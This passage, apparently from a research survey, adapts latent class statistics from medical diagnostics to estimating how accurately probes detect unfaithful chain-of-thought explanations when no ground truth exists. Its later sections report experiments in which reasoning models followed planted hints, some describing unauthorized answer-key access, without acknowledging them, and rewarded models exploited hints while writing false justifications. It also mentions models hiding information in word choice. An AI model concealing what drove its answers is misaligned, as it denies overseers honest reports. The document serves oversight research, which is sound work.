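The second population adds no information if its prevalence equals the first's, and the estimates are unstable if the two are merely close. Suppose the second set of explanations had a prevalence of 25% instead of 5%. Each probe's flag rates in the two sets would differ by only 3.5 percentage points, and with 1,000 explanations in each set, the standard error of that difference would be about 2 points. Simulations in *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) showed how the precision of the estimates depends on the gap in prevalence.

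The assumption of equal error rates is harder to check. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, stress that a test's accuracy depends on the biology of the population. In the simulations in *Diagnosing diagnostic tests*, when sensitivity differed between populations, the estimated sensitivity was biased towards the value in the population with more disease, because that population supplies most of the evidence about sensitivity.

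Suppose that in the running example both probes still have a sensitivity of 0.80 in the first set, but only 0.60 in the second. The Hui-Walter calculation gives a sensitivity of 0.82 for both sets and a specificity of 0.89. It puts the prevalence in the second set at 2.4%, less than half the true 5%. These values satisfy all six equations exactly, so the overseer could not detect the error from the counts.

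Researchers therefore have to defend the assumption from what they know about the populations. *Latent class evaluation of the performance of serological tests*, a study of brucellosis in Tanzanian livestock, compared pastoralist herds with others. It argued that the tests should work equally well in both because the animals were largely of the same breeds and the laboratories used common protocols. An overseer who compared explanations from two kinds of task would need to argue similarly that unfaithfulness was equally easy to detect in both.

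The alternative is to estimate accuracy separately for each group, which takes more data. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* describes this choice for a trial of a tuberculosis test in vaccinated and unvaccinated cattle. Assuming the test is equally accurate in both groups would give similar precision with about 40,000 samples instead of 80,000, but this reduction would be spurious if the accuracies differed.

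More populations can help when there are two or more probes. With *R* probes and *S* populations, there are 2*R* + *S* unknowns and *S*(2^*R* − 1) independent counts. With a single probe, there are always two more unknowns than independent counts, however many populations there are.

Analysts can let the prevalence depend on features of each case instead of sorting cases into populations. In a simulation of cattle disease, *Evaluation of Bayesian Hui-Walter and logistic regression latent class models* (2023) found that models with this individual-level information came closer to the true error rates than the classic Hui-Walter model did. For model explanations, the features might include the type of task or the length of the text.

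### An algorithm for any number of probes

Most larger problems have no simple formulas. The standard algorithm comes from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) and also handles verdicts with more than two categories. Walter and Irwig describe one of the paper's datasets, in which five anaesthetists rated patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale, which required estimating 60 error rates.

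EM stands for expectation-maximisation. The idea is that if the overseer knew which explanations were unfaithful, estimating the error rates would be simple counting, and if the overseer knew the error rates, it would be easy to work out how likely each explanation is to be unfaithful. The algorithm starts with a guess and alternates between the two calculations. For yes-or-no verdicts, it works as follows:

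1. Give each explanation a weight, meaning its current probability of being unfaithful. A simple start is 1 if most probes flag it and 0 otherwise.
2. Set the prevalence to the average weight.
3. For each probe, set the sensitivity to the total weight of the explanations it flagged, divided by the total weight of all explanations. Set the specificity in the same way, but using 1 minus the weight, and counting the explanations the probe cleared.
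4. For each explanation, calculate the two products in the pattern formula, including the factors *p* and 1 − *p*. The new weight is the first product divided by the sum of both.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the numbers stop changing.

In the running example, majority voting initially classes 28.8% of the explanations as unfaithful. Step 3 then estimates each probe's sensitivity at 0.845 and its specificity at 0.907. One more pass changes these to 0.820 and 0.896 but barely changes the estimated prevalence, which takes about 15 passes to come within 0.1 percentage points of 30%. Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure", though a computer does 15 passes almost instantly.

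The final weights give the probability that an explanation is unfaithful: 99.5% if all three probes flag it, 86% if two do, 14% if one does, and 0.5% if none do. An explanation cleared by a single probe still had a 9% chance of being unfaithful, so clearance by all three is much stronger evidence of faithfulness, provided the probes err independently.

The algorithm's result depends on the starting weights. If every explanation starts with the same weight, step 3 gives each probe identical flag rates for both classes, and the weights never change. If explanations that most probes *clear* start with high weights, the algorithm can converge on a different answer.

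### The mirror solution

Every latent class model of this kind has a second solution that fits the data equally well, because the likelihood does not depend on which of the two classes is called "unfaithful". Swapping the names changes the prevalence to 1 − prevalence, the sensitivity to 1 − specificity, and the specificity to 1 − sensitivity.

| | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
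| Original | 70% faithful, 30% unfaithful | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Mirror | 30% faithful, 70% unfaithful | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.70 |

Both rows predict the same number of explanations with each pattern of verdicts. In the mirror solution, most explanations are unfaithful and the probes are usually wrong. More data or more probes would not show which solution is correct, because the mirror solution would fit those too.

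The remedy is to require that the probes be better than chance, meaning that J is above zero. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) proves that this leaves exactly one solution for repeated judgements with common error rates. If a test's two error rates add up to less than 1 in one solution, they add up to more than 1 in the mirror solution, which the constraint rules out.

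Hui and Walter impose the constraint only on the established test. That is enough, because the observed agreement shows whether the other test is positively or negatively correlated with it. An overseer would likewise need outside evidence that at least one probe flags unfaithful explanations more often than faithful ones. This is a much weaker requirement than knowing the probe's error rates, but the verdicts alone cannot satisfy it.

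### Adding prior knowledge

Bayesian methods let researchers include what they already know about the tests. They express that knowledge as a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible value is before they see the data, and then use the data to update it to a posterior distribution. They can therefore analyse even two tests in one population, where there are more unknowns than counts.

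Joseph, Gyorkos and Coupal used this approach for *Strongyloides*, an intestinal worm, in *Bayesian Estimation of Disease Prevalence and the Parameters of Diagnostic Tests* (1995). Among 162 Cambodian refugees who arrived in Montreal in 1982 and 1983, stool examination was positive for 25% and a blood test for 77%. The researchers asked a panel of experts for ranges that probably contained each test's error rates. For example, the panel put the sensitivity of stool examination between 5% and 45%, and its specificity between 90% and 100%. The researchers gave prevalence a flat prior, with every value from 0 to 100% equally plausible.

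Joseph and colleagues turned each range into a prior using a beta distribution, which belongs to a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Such a prior is like having results from an imaginary group of patients. The prior for the stool test's specificity was equivalent to testing 75 uninfected people and getting about 71 negative results.

They calculated the posterior with the Gibbs sampler, which alternates between two steps much as EM does but draws values at random. It first uses the current error rates and prevalence to draw the number of truly infected people for each combination of test results. It then uses those numbers to draw new error rates and a new prevalence. They ran 20,500 cycles and discarded the first 500. The spread of the remaining draws shows how uncertain each quantity is.

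The median estimate of the prevalence was 76%, with a 95% interval from 52% to 91%. The interval became 41% to 91% when the researchers widened all the prior ranges by 10 percentage points, and 58% to 94% when they narrowed them by the same amount. Some of the estimates depended mostly on their priors. The interval for the blood test's specificity was 31% to 96% before the data were included and 36% to 95% afterward, because only about 39 of the refugees were likely to be uninfected, which left little data for estimating specificity.

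A bigger survey would not have removed this dependence on the prior. With two tests, unlimited data would still leave a range of solutions like the three rows in the earlier table, and the prior would determine how plausible each one was. But ignoring the uncertainty about a test's sensitivity and specificity is worse. Using the blood test alone, Joseph and colleagues got a prevalence interval of 23% to 99%. When they treated its sensitivity and specificity as exactly 80% and 70%, the same data gave an interval of 78% to 99%.

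Lewis and Torgerson insist that informative priors be well justified, because they can strongly influence the results. An overseer could perhaps base these priors on cases where the answer is known, if the probes make similar errors on those cases and on ordinary explanations.

In a Bayesian analysis, a sampler may switch between a solution and its mirror, a problem known as label switching, and averaging its draws then mixes the two. In the running example, an equal mix would give a prevalence of 50%, a sensitivity of 0.45 and a specificity of 0.55. These values match neither solution and would make the probe useless. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, prevent this by giving zero prior probability to any sensitivity below 1 minus the specificity.

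This constraint also changes priors that are meant to be neutral. Denwood, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic test evaluation*, point out that requiring J to be positive makes flat priors for sensitivity and specificity favour high values of both. The prior mean for sensitivity rises from 0.50 to 0.67. They also advise researchers to establish that a model is identifiable before fitting it, rather than rely on the sampler's output looking reasonable, because a Bayesian program will return estimates whether or not the data can determine them.

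## What happens when tests share errors

Conditional independence fails whenever something besides the true state makes two tests more likely to give the same result. With only three tests, no counts are left over to detect this, so it makes sense to start with how the tests can go wrong.

### Why tests make the same mistakes

Tests most often share errors because some cases are harder than others. For example, Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Class Analysis*, note that the standard stool examination for schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, often misses light infections because the number of eggs in the stool varies from day to day. If a second test also tends to miss light infections, the two tests will miss many of the same patients. Some explanations are probably harder to check than others, too. Any probe should catch an explanation that leaves out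 the model's main reason more easily than one that leaves out a minor reason.

Tests can also share a biological target. Okkaoglu and colleagues describe four HIV tests, two of which look for antibodies to the proteins p24 and gp120. Both are structural proteins of the virus and provoke closely related antibody responses, so a patient who responds weakly to one may well respond weakly to the other. The equivalent for explanations would be two probes that use the same language model as a judge and therefore share its errors.

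A third cause is a confounder, another condition that can make several tests positive at once. Koukounari and colleagues point out that chlamydia can cause many of the symptoms that people with urogenital schistosomiasis report, such as pain on urination and genital ulcers. If researchers treat each symptom as a separate test, a patient with chlamydia but not schistosomiasis may have several false positives.

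Self-reports can also share errors. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers*, discusses a survey that asked 954 University of Maryland graduates three differently worded questions about failing grades. Among those who had received a D or an F according to the registrar's records, 26% denied it in answer to the first question and 25% in answer to the third. A latent class model that assumed independent errors estimated these rates at 2% and 1%. Graduates who had forgotten a bad grade, or preferred not to admit it, presumably gave the same wrong answer each time.

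Dependence can occasionally be negative. In childhood tuberculosis, a heavy bacterial load makes laboratory tests more likely to detect the disease but may make the skin test less likely to detect it. Negative dependence makes tests look worse than they are, while positive dependence, which is more common, makes them look better.

How strongly the errors of two tests depend on each other varies a good deal. In *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021) measured this dependence on a scale where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical errors. For two tests for toxoplasmosis in pigs, they calculated 0.33 for positive results and 0.49 for negative ones. For a stool test and a blood test for *Strongyloides*, the figures were 0.18 and 0.17.

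### The running example with shared errors

Suppose probes A and B share errors while C still errs independently. Each probe keeps its sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.90. If A and B erred independently, they would both flag 64% of unfaithful explanations (0.80 × 0.80). If they always agreed, they would both flag 80%. We take the halfway point, 72%, so their covariance among unfaithful explanations is 0.08, half the maximum. They would both flag 1% of faithful explanations if they erred independently and 10% if they always agreed. The halfway point is 5.5%, which gives a covariance of 0.045. On the scale Schoneberg and colleagues use, both covariances are 0.5, at the high end of what they measured.

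In a set of 10,000 explanations, A and B now both miss 360 unfaithful ones, where chance would give 120. They both wrongly flag 385 faithful ones, where chance would give 70. The overseer sees only the pattern of verdicts:

| Verdicts | Independent errors | A and B share errors |
|---|---|---|
| All three flag | 15.4% | 17.7% |
| Only A and B flag | 4.5% | 7.8% |
| Only A and C flag | 4.5% | 2.2% |
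| Only B and C flag | 4.5% | 2.2% |
| Only A flags | 6.6% | 3.3% |
| Only B flags | 6.6% | 3.3% |
| Only C flags | 6.6% | 8.9% |
| None flags | 51.3% | 54.6% |

An overseer who assumes independence would apply the three-probe formulas from the last section to the right-hand column:

1. Each probe still flags 31% of explanations. A and B both flag 0.3 × 0.72 + 0.7 × 0.055 = 0.2545, so their covariance is 0.2545 − 0.0961 = 0.1584. The covariance of C with each of the others is still 0.1029.
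2. All three flag 0.3 × 0.72 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.055 × 0.1 = 0.17665. The three-way moment is 0.17665 − 0.31 × (0.2545 + 0.199 + 0.199) + 2 × 0.31³ = 0.03396.
3. V is 0.03396 / √(0.1584 × 0.1029 × 0.1029) = 0.829.
4. The prevalence is 0.5 − √(0.25 − 1/(4 + 0.829²)) = 0.309, so *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.2133.
5. For A and B, J is √(0.1584 / 0.2133) = 0.862. For C, the ratio of covariances is 0.1029² / 0.1584 = 0.0668, so J is √(0.0668 / 0.2133) = 0.560.
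6. For A and B, the sensitivity is 0.31 + 0.691 × 0.862 = 0.91, and the specificity is 1 − (0.31 − 0.309 × 0.862) = 0.96. The same formulas give C a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.86.

All three probes are equally accurate, but the method makes the two that share errors look excellent and the independent one, C, look mediocre. An overseer who had to drop one would therefore drop C, even though it is the most informative. These wrong estimates exactly reproduce every percentage in the right-hand column, so no test of fit would detect the error.

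The model attributes the extra agreement between A and B to their accuracy. When both flag an explanation and C clears it, the fitted model gives a 98% probability that the explanation is unfaithful, but the true probability is 55%.

The errors grow with the strength of the dependence:

| Correlation between A's and B's errors | A and B: sensitivity, specificity | C: sensitivity, specificity | Prevalence |
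|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80, 0.90 | 0.80, 0.90 | 30.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.84, 0.92 | 0.75, 0.88 | 30.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.91, 0.96 | 0.70, 0.86 | 30.9% |
| 1 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.64, 0.84 | 31.0% |

In the last row, A and B always give the same verdict, and the model estimates that both are perfect. C's figures therefore match those we got earlier by scoring one probe against another as if the second were never wrong. Adding a copy of a probe makes latent class analysis give the same results as the method it was supposed to replace.

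#### When unfaithful explanations are rare

The estimated prevalence hardly changes in that table, which covers the set where 30% of explanations are unfaithful. In the set where 5% are unfaithful, a correlation of 0.5 raises the estimated prevalence to 10.5%, more than double the true value. Most of the explanations that both A and B flag in this set are faithful, but the model counts nearly all of them as unfaithful. C often doesn't flag them, so its estimated sensitivity falls to 0.39.

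The two-population method does not protect against shared errors. If the overseer applies it to A and B in these two sets, it returns a sensitivity of 0.91 and a specificity of 0.96 and again fits the counts exactly. C's apparent sensitivity is 0.70 in one set and 0.39 in the other, which hints at the problem. But the overseer might reasonably conclude that C works less well on the second kind of explanation.

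#### When every probe finds the same cases hard

Differences in difficulty usually affect all the probes. Suppose half of the unfaithful explanations are blatant and each probe flags 95% of them, while the other half are subtle and each probe flags 65%. The average sensitivity is still 0.80, and the probes err independently within each half. If 30% of all explanations are unfaithful, the independence model estimates 26.5% and puts each probe's sensitivity at 0.86. The model in effect counts some of the subtle cases as faithful, so it treats the probes' failures to flag them as correct results.

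Pepe and Janes give a real example in which the truth was known. Three hearing tests on 666 subjects had positively dependent errors, and all three looked much better under the independence model than they were:

| Hearing test | Sensitivity: model | Sensitivity: true | Specificity: model | Specificity: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
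| 3 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.46 |

The model estimated the prevalence of hearing impairment at 54%, when it was 42%. It was even less accurate for subjects who tested negative on all three tests, estimating that under 1% of them were impaired when 23% were.

### Three ways to model shared errors

Statisticians have proposed several models that drop the independence assumption. The most direct adds a covariance term for each pair of tests that might share errors. Vacek described this approach in 1985, and Dendukuri and Joseph developed a Bayesian version in 2001. For A and B among unfaithful explanations, with covariance *c*, the probabilities are

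both flag: sensitivity of A × sensitivity of B + *c*

only A flags: sensitivity of A × (1 − sensitivity of B) − *c*

only B flags: (1 − sensitivity of A) × sensitivity of B − *c*

both clear: (1 − sensitivity of A) × (1 − sensitivity of B) + *c*.

The covariance term raises the probability of each pattern where the probes agree and lowers the probability of each pattern where they disagree by the same amount, so neither probe's sensitivity changes. It cannot exceed the smaller sensitivity minus the product of the two sensitivities, or some of the probabilities would be negative. A second term makes the same adjustment for faithful explanations.

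Qu, Tan and Kutner proposed a different model in 1996, which suits cases that vary in difficulty. Each case has a hidden score *z*, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that makes it easier or harder to detect. Statisticians call this a random effect. For an unfaithful explanation,

P(probe flags, given *z*) = Φ(*a* + *b* × *z*),

where Φ converts any number into a probability using the normal curve. Each probe has its own *a*, and *b* measures how strongly the probe depends on the score. If every *b* is zero, the errors are independent. Averaged over all unfaithful cases, the sensitivity is Φ(*a* / √(1 + *b*²)). Keddie and colleagues use a close relative of this formula. With a median sensitivity of 65% and a *b* of 1, the middle half of infected patients in their model have a chance of detection between 48% and 78%.

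One score per case cannot describe every pattern of shared errors. If tests A and B share one weakness while C and D share an unrelated one, the model needs a second score, which makes it slower to fit and harder to estimate.

Log-linear models, the third approach, give each pattern of verdicts a weight. Within one class,

log(weight) = λ_A *y*_A + λ_B *y*_B + λ_C *y*_C + λ_AB *y*_A *y*_B,

where *y* is 1 if the probe flags and 0 if it clears. Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights gives the probabilities, which therefore always lie between 0 and 1. The last term applies only when A and B both flag, and λ_AB is the logarithm of an odds ratio. In the running example, the odds that B flags an unfaithful explanation are 9 to 1 if A flags it and 2 to 3 if A clears it. The ratio of these odds is 13.5, so λ_AB is 2.6. To get a probe's sensitivity from this model, researchers add up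 the probabilities of all the patterns in which it flags.

These models all add unknowns. Schoneberg and colleagues write out the full set of dependencies for three tests, which takes three pairwise terms and one three-way term in each class. That makes 15 unknowns but only seven counts. Their algorithm holds the dependencies fixed while it estimates the accuracies, then updates the dependencies and repeats. The counts alone cannot determine the answer, so it depends on the starting values. With four tests, pairwise terms alone bring the total to 21 unknowns, with 15 counts. Researchers normally have to decide in advance which tests share errors.

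### Different assumptions can fit equally well

Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that a model that assumes the wrong form of dependence between tests can give biased estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. With few tests, comparing how well the models fit may not reveal which form is right.

Random effects and finite mixtures are two ways to model errors that tests share. A random effect model assumes that difficulty varies smoothly from case to case, whereas a finite mixture model assumes that some cases are so clear that every test gets them right, and that errors occur only among the rest. For example, if half of the unfaithful explanations are clear cases, a probe that catches all of those and 60% of the others has a sensitivity of 0.80. Few studies have as many as ten tests. Koukounari and colleagues, summarising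 the research, say that the two models can give substantially different estimates and are typically very hard to tell apart with ten or fewer.

The running example shows how complete the ambiguity can be. Add a fourth probe, D, with a sensitivity of 0.80, a specificity of 0.90 and independent errors. There are now 15 counts and, if one pair shares errors in both classes, 11 unknowns. Yet two quite different accounts predict exactly the same share of explanations for all 16 patterns of verdicts:

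| Pair that shares errors | A and B: sensitivity, specificity | C and D: sensitivity, specificity | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.80, 0.90 | 0.80, 0.90 | 30.0% |
| C and D | 0.91, 0.96 | 0.70, 0.86 | 30.9% |

The first row gives the true values. In the second, C and D have a correlation of 0.29 among unfaithful explanations and 0.21 among faithful ones, which are ordinary values. Knowing that A and B use the same judge would help an overseer choose between the rows, but collecting a million more verdicts would not.

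### Looking for the dependent pair in the data

Analysts often try to infer the dependence from the data anyway. They fit the independence model, look for the pair of tests it fits worst, and add a dependence term for that pair. A popular tool is the residual correlation plot, which shows each pair's observed correlation minus the correlation the fitted model predicts.

*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) tested this practice on simulated data from four tests. Tests 1 and 2 shared errors among patients with the disease, and all other errors were independent. The simulations varied the sample size from 500 to 5,000, the prevalence between 20% and 50%, the strength of the dependence, and the tests' accuracy. This gave 504 settings, with 1,000 datasets for each.

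The plots correctly pointed to tests 1 and 2 in only 12.1% of the datasets. In 64.9%, they pointed to tests 3 and 4, which shared no errors. Two kinds of chi-squared statistic, which compare predicted and observed counts, performed about as badly. When the dependence was stronger, with a correlation of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the plots pointed to the right pair less often (9.2% of datasets instead of 15.3%) and to tests 3 and 4 more often.

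The researchers explain that the independence model tends to fit the pair of tests that agrees most. In one setting, all four tests had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9. Shared errors raised the agreement between tests 1 and 2 from 82% to 87%. The fitted model overstated the accuracy of those two tests, which brought its predicted agreement to 86%. It then predicted only 79% agreement between tests 3 and 4, when the actual figure was 82%, so those tests seemed to have a problem.

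The plots did work in a few settings where tests 3 and 4 were much more accurate than the other two. In the clearest of these, they flagged the correct pair every time and no others. But the independence model's estimates were already unbiased there, so the plots weren't needed.

The plots do not always reveal even that *something* is wrong. They showed some misfit in 74% of datasets overall, but in only 59% of those with 500 patients. Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues had already found, in *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*, that overall tests of fit can have little power in small samples. A good fit is also weak evidence that the model is right. In an example from *MetaBayesDTA*, an independence model of a dementia questionnaire fitted satisfactorily, but the questionnaire's estimated sensitivity and specificity both fell once the researchers allowed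 for dependence.

Larger samples make misfit easier to see, but they also make the wrong estimates look more certain. Across the 2024 simulations, the independence model typically overestimated the sensitivities of the two dependent tests by about 9 percentage points. Its 95% intervals contained the true sensitivity about 18% of the time overall, but only about 5% of the time with 5,000 patients, because the intervals had narrowed around the wrong value.

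### How much the choice of model matters

Keddie and colleagues measured the damage from shared errors in a simulation based on melioidosis, a bacterial infection. They simulated 500 people, half of them infected, who each took four blood tests that shared errors and a culture test that was independent of them. They then analysed 1,000 datasets from each scenario with several models.

When the blood tests shared errors among infected people, the independence model underestimated the specificity of culture. Its 95% intervals contained the true value, 0.99, in 8.3% of the datasets. Some infected people test negative on most or all of the blood tests, so the model classifies them as healthy. When culture correctly detects their infection, the model counts the result as a false positive. As with probe C, the model attributes the other tests' errors to the independent test. Intervals from a model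 that allowed for the dependence contained the true value in 96.9% of the datasets.

A model that allowed for dependence only among uninfected people, the wrong class, did not help. Its figure was 8.4%, practically the same as the independence model's.

The researchers then reanalysed results from 320 patients with fever at a hospital in northeast Thailand. Each patient had a culture test and four blood tests, including an indirect haemagglutination test (IHA). In every model, the researchers assumed that culture never gives a false positive.

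| Assumption about the blood tests' errors | Culture sensitivity (95% interval) | IHA specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 61% (53–69) | 87% (79–93) |
| Shared among infected patients | 60% (52–69) | 84% (75–92) |
| Shared among uninfected patients | 74% (59–97) | 75% (61–88) |
| Shared in both groups | 67% (57–79) | 76% (66–84) |

The data contain evidence against independence. All five tests were positive for 69 patients, while the independence model predicted 49 and the most general model predicted 65. The evidence for choosing among the other three models is much weaker. The general model had the best predictive performance, but the other two were close behind, and they give different estimates of the share of infections that culture misses (40% and 26%), so Albert and Dodd's problem occurs in real data.

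Keddie and colleagues recommend allowing for dependence among infected patients even when researchers are unsure it exists. In their simulations, doing so reduced precision by at most 2% when the errors were actually independent. Allowing for dependence in both infected and uninfected patients had greater drawbacks. The estimates for culture became less precise, and the fitting procedure had problems in 3% to 13% of datasets, depending on the scenario.

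### How well log-linear models do

Okkaoglu and colleagues (2026) tested log-linear models as an easier alternative. They based their simulations on tests for HIV, visceral leishmaniasis and childhood tuberculosis, plus the melioidosis scenario from Keddie and colleagues. For each, they generated data with all three forms of dependence, so they often fitted the log-linear model to data that did not follow its formula.

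When the researchers specified which pairs of tests were dependent, the model usually had much less bias than the independence model. It was also fast, taking 1.3 seconds on one dataset of 2,000 patients, compared with 4.1 seconds for a covariance model and about 51 minutes for a random-effect model. It did not reduce bias in the HIV scenario, because the independence model's estimates were already unbiased there.

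The correct model still needed a lot of data. In the tuberculosis scenario with 2,000 patients, it overestimated the sensitivity of culture by 7 percentage points on average, even when the data followed the log-linear formula exactly. The error was much smaller with 5,000 patients. Only about a quarter of the simulated children had tuberculosis, and the model had to estimate both the tests' accuracy and their dependence from that quarter.

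To avoid choosing the pairs in advance, the researchers also tried including an interaction term for every pair, with shrinkage priors that pull each term towards zero unless the data provide enough evidence for it. When the model allowed dependence only among patients with the disease, this worked nearly as well as knowing the right pairs, and 99.5% of the fits converged, meaning the sampler settled on a stable answer.

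It worked much less well when the model allowed dependence in both groups. Only 78% of the fits converged, and with 5,000 patients only 43% to 59% did. Five tests form ten pairs in each group, so this model has 20 interaction terms as well as the usual 11 unknowns. The total of 31 equals the number of independent counts that five tests provide, which leaves no degrees of freedom. The fits that converged were still less biased than the independence model, but with 2,000 patients they identified only 13% to 15% of the truly dependent pairs, using the usual 95% criterion.

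There is no obvious reason to expect probes of explanations to share errors in only one class. Two probes could easily miss the same subtle omissions and raise the same false alarms about oddly worded but faithful text. An overseer would then face the situation where shrinkage priors did worst.

### Independence compared with a perfect reference

Despite these problems, Keddie and colleagues conclude that a latent class model that assumes the tests' errors are independent is much better than the usual alternative, which treats an imperfect test as perfect. In their simulations, treating culture as a perfect reference made the blood tests' specificity look 10 to 20 percentage points too low, and the 95% intervals for that specificity did not contain the true value in any scenario. The independence model's intervals contained it about 95% of the time, even when the errors were not independent.

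The independence model's advantage is smaller in the running example. With the errors of A and B correlated at 0.5, treating B as perfect gives A a sensitivity of 0.82 and a specificity of 0.92. These are closer to the truth than the independence model's 0.91 and 0.96, because the shared errors again offset the usual bias. For C, treating B as perfect gives 0.64 and 0.84, slightly worse than the model's 0.70 and 0.86, and it also assumes that B makes no errors. The independence model is better overall, but not by much. It did well in the simulations partly because the culture test shared no errors with the blood tests and was almost never falsely positive.

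Knowing the true state of a few cases may help more than modeling the errors better. According to a summary by the National Institutes of Health, Albert and Dodd considered in a follow-up paper what happens when researchers can establish the true state for a fraction of cases. Even a small percentage of such cases made the estimates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence. Koukounari and colleagues likewise concluded that such cases are necessary for schistosomiasis where prevalence is low. For explanations, known-answer cases would have to serve this purpose.

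## How each probe works and how it goes wrong

Probes that depend on the same ingredient probably share errors, as medical tests that depend on the same biology tend to do. An overseer who wants to combine probes therefore has to know what each one does to the model and what, besides unfaithfulness, can make it flag an explanation. Of the six main families of probes, five can test a chain of thought, and the sixth tests explanations that single out parts of the input. Most of the original papers report a "faithfulness rate", the share of explanations that the probe does not flag.

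### Planted hints

This probe gives the model a reason for its answer that the researcher already knows about. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Choose another option, add a hint that points to it, and ask again.
3. Keep the case only if the answer changes to the hinted option.
4. Read the new chain of thought. Clear it if it acknowledges the hint's influence, and flag it if it doesn't.

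In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this procedure on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions. The table shows the five text hints, where B is the hinted option, and how often the models acknowledged each hint after following it.

| Hint type | What the prompt contains | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose B for this question in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor who is an expert in the subject believes the answer is B | 53.9% |
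| Metadata | Formatting tags that include an answer key, which gives B | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automated grading system expects B | 77.7% |
| Unethical | Unauthorized access to the answer key has shown that the answer is B | 79.4% |

(A sixth type, the visual pattern, moves the hinted option to the top of the list and adds no text.)

In 2025, Anthropic used similar hints on two reasoning models and got much lower figures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. For the class of hints that included unauthorized access, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were substantially longer on average, so the models were not leaving it out to save space.

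Anthropic then trained Claude on hard maths and coding problems, expecting a model that relied more on its reasoning to report more of it too. The share of chains that mentioned the hint rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one question set and 20% on another. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to do so in over 99% of cases, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often wrote a false justification for the wrong answer instead.

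These results are good evidence that a chain of thought can omit something that decided the answer, but weaker evidence of how often this happens, because the rate depends heavily on the details of the test. Young measured an acknowledgement rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek R1, nearly twice Anthropic's figure, and suggests that more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement may explain the difference. The rate also depends on which text counts as the explanation. In a rough keyword search, Young found hint-related words in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning traces but in only 28.6% of the final answers that users see.

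#### Errors of the hint probe

The probe can flag a faithful explanation as unfaithful if the answer changed for some reason other than the hint's content. Adding any text to a prompt can change the answer when two options are almost equally likely, and an answer that moves at random to one of three other options will land on the hinted one a third of the time. The chain of thought then has no influence from the hint's content to report, but the probe still flags the explanation for not mentioning the hint. Researchers can reduce this error by checking that models switch to the hinted answer more often than chance would predict, and Anthropic says it verified that the models used the hints.

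The judge that reads the chain is another source of error. Researchers usually use a second language model as the judge, because a keyword search would also count a chain that mentions the hint only to reject it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, compared such a judge with their own reading of 100 chains. They found an acknowledgement in 16 chains. The judge found only five of those and reported acknowledgements in nine other chains. It still agreed with them 80% of the time, because most of the chains clearly acknowledged nothing. A stronger judge reported only one false acknowledgement but missed about as many real ones. Different graders can also give quite different acknowledgement rates for the same chains.

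The probe misses unfaithful explanations because it tests for only one influence. A model might say that the professor influenced its answer but not mention its habit of choosing the first option, and the probe would still count the explanation as faithful.

The probe also has limited coverage. It produced a verdict in only about a third of Young's runs with the five text hints, because the answer did not switch in the rest. And it tests the explanations that models write when a hint is present, not the ones an overseer would see in ordinary use. To estimate from these results how common unfaithful explanations are, an overseer has to assume that models report planted influences about as often as natural ones.

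### Damage to the reasoning text

If a model's written reasoning helps produce its answer, damaging the reasoning should sometimes change the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), introduced four ways to test this on a model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

| Damage | Procedure | Flag if the answer |
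|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Cut the chain off after some sentence and ask for the answer | stays the same |
| Inserted mistake | Have a second model put an error into one sentence, then let the tested model continue from there | stays the same |
| Filler tokens | Replace the chain with dots | stays the same |
| Paraphrase | Have a second model reword the beginning, then let the tested model continue | changes |

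In one of their questions, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two percentages and chose 7.2%. The researchers then changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20%. The model continued from the error, got 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. Because the answer changed, the original reasoning passes this probe.

A model could in principle hide information in its choice of words, and the paraphrase probe tests for this by rewording the explanation. Rewording would destroy the hidden information, so in this probe a drop in accuracy would suggest a problem. Lanham and colleagues found that rewording barely affected accuracy. They also used filler tokens to test whether a model benefits simply from having more text to process before it answers, and saw no benefit.

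They meant each test to rule out one way of being unfaithful, not to be conclusive, and they say that without ground truth it is unclear how much weight each deserves. Later researchers have nevertheless used the tests to score individual explanations. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the probability of the original answer falls after the damage, which gives a score from −1 to 1 instead of a yes or no.

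#### Why easy questions cause false flags

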